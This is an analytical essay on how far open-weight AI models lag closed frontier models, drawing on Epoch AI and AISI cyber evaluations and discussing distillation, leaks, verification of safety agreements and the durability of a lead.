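In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. It compared them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open model and found the last date when the leading closed model at the time was not clearly better.

Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, illustrates the difficulty. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5), and its margin of error overlaps with Gemini 3 Pro's. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is clearly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the average lag rises to six months.

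The average difference in scores was 8 points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. "Four months" is therefore at the low end of what the same data support. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers may hold back their best models.

A narrower July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. A set of 70 tasks tests individual skills, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. In a second test, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

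| Test | Open model | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | Best available each day | Leading closed models | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, separate cyber skills | GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, separate cyber skills | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
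| AISI, simulated network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Leading closed models | 6 to 7 months |

The gap narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI had measured through most of 2025. It may widen again, because the open models had only matched closed ones from before the large jump in cyber skills that AISI saw in April 2026. The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities.

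All these figures show how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now. As scaling01 makes clear in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, this is different from how long the laggard will take to reach the leader's present position. A laggard 8 points behind needs about seven months to do so if it gains 14 points a year, and nearly ten months if it gains 10.

The choice of test matters just as much. Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivals leading American models on key benchmarks. That doesn't refute Amodei's claim, which was about cyber capabilities. Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when British and American government evaluators tested it on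 offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder. It still completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, TechInformed reported.

### Copying or independent discovery

A short lag doesn't show that the later laboratory copied. Two laboratories with similar ideas and chips may reach the same result a few months apart, as the surveys of simultaneous invention suggest. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* gives Z.ai's own skill as the simplest explanation for its success, and notes that the company has been developing this line of models since 2021. DeepSeek has also developed its own efficiency methods.

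If a final training run takes three months, as Epoch AI assumes, a laboratory four months behind the leader has only about a month to work out what the leader did before starting its own run. That is very little time to start from nothing, so it was probably already working on something similar. Distillation can be quicker because it can improve a model the laboratory has already trained.

Copying should also produce uneven skills, since a company can distil only the answers it can get, and closed developers try to block dangerous requests. Kimi K3's weakness on cyber tasks fits this pattern, and The Decoder's headline suggests distillation as a possible reason. But Moonshot may have put less work into those skills. Both copying and independent work probably contribute, and the lag alone doesn't show how much each does.

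### Whether the leader decides what the laggard learns

The leader has limited control over what rivals learn about capabilities it has already released. It can refuse to explain its methods, but rivals may still study its model, hire its staff or work out the methods themselves. A laggard may also get similar knowledge from an open model.

Leaks weaken the threat to stop sharing. In Stafford and Trager's main example, the laggard loses 9.0 if it is permanently denied one unit of ordinary knowledge. If each period lasts a month and the laggard gets the unit elsewhere after six months, it loses only 2.4. The leader's loss from sharing falls by the same amount, because it would soon have lost exclusive use of the knowledge anyway. Leaks therefore make it easier to keep a promise to share, but harder to enforce a promise to stay out of the race.

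The leader has more control over what it hasn't released. It can keep its strongest models for internal use or for selected customers, so that rivals can't distil them. A government can also restrict chips more easily than ideas.

### Whether rivals can see each other comply

Companies can't easily see what models their rivals are training until those models are released. A company that broke an agreement to slow down could use a stronger model internally for months before anyone outside tested it.

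The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't solve this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that outside auditors are to check each company's safety controls and report to a committee of that company's board. Rivals don't automatically learn the results, and no Chinese company signed.

Amodei has proposed giving independent evaluators employee-like access to AI companies, including their training processes. That could reveal a breach much sooner, if the evaluators are allowed to tell the other companies what they find. In the earlier pacing example, quick detection mattered most when the danger was barely high enough to justify an agreement.

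### Whether being first lasts

AI developers that take the lead have so far held it only briefly. In Epoch AI's record of leading models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on 31 March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's o3 on 16 April. Followers can also reduce the value of a lead by charging less. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

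This is evidence against treating each new model as a winner-takes-all prize. It is much weaker evidence about a milestone such as AI that can automate its own development, because nobody has yet shown what happens after such a milestone. Epoch AI expects leading companies to increasingly use their best models to speed up their own research, which could widen the gap even if rivals had the same number of chips. A four-month lead would then be worth more than it is now, because the leader might have moved further ahead by the time a rival had spent four months trying to catch up.
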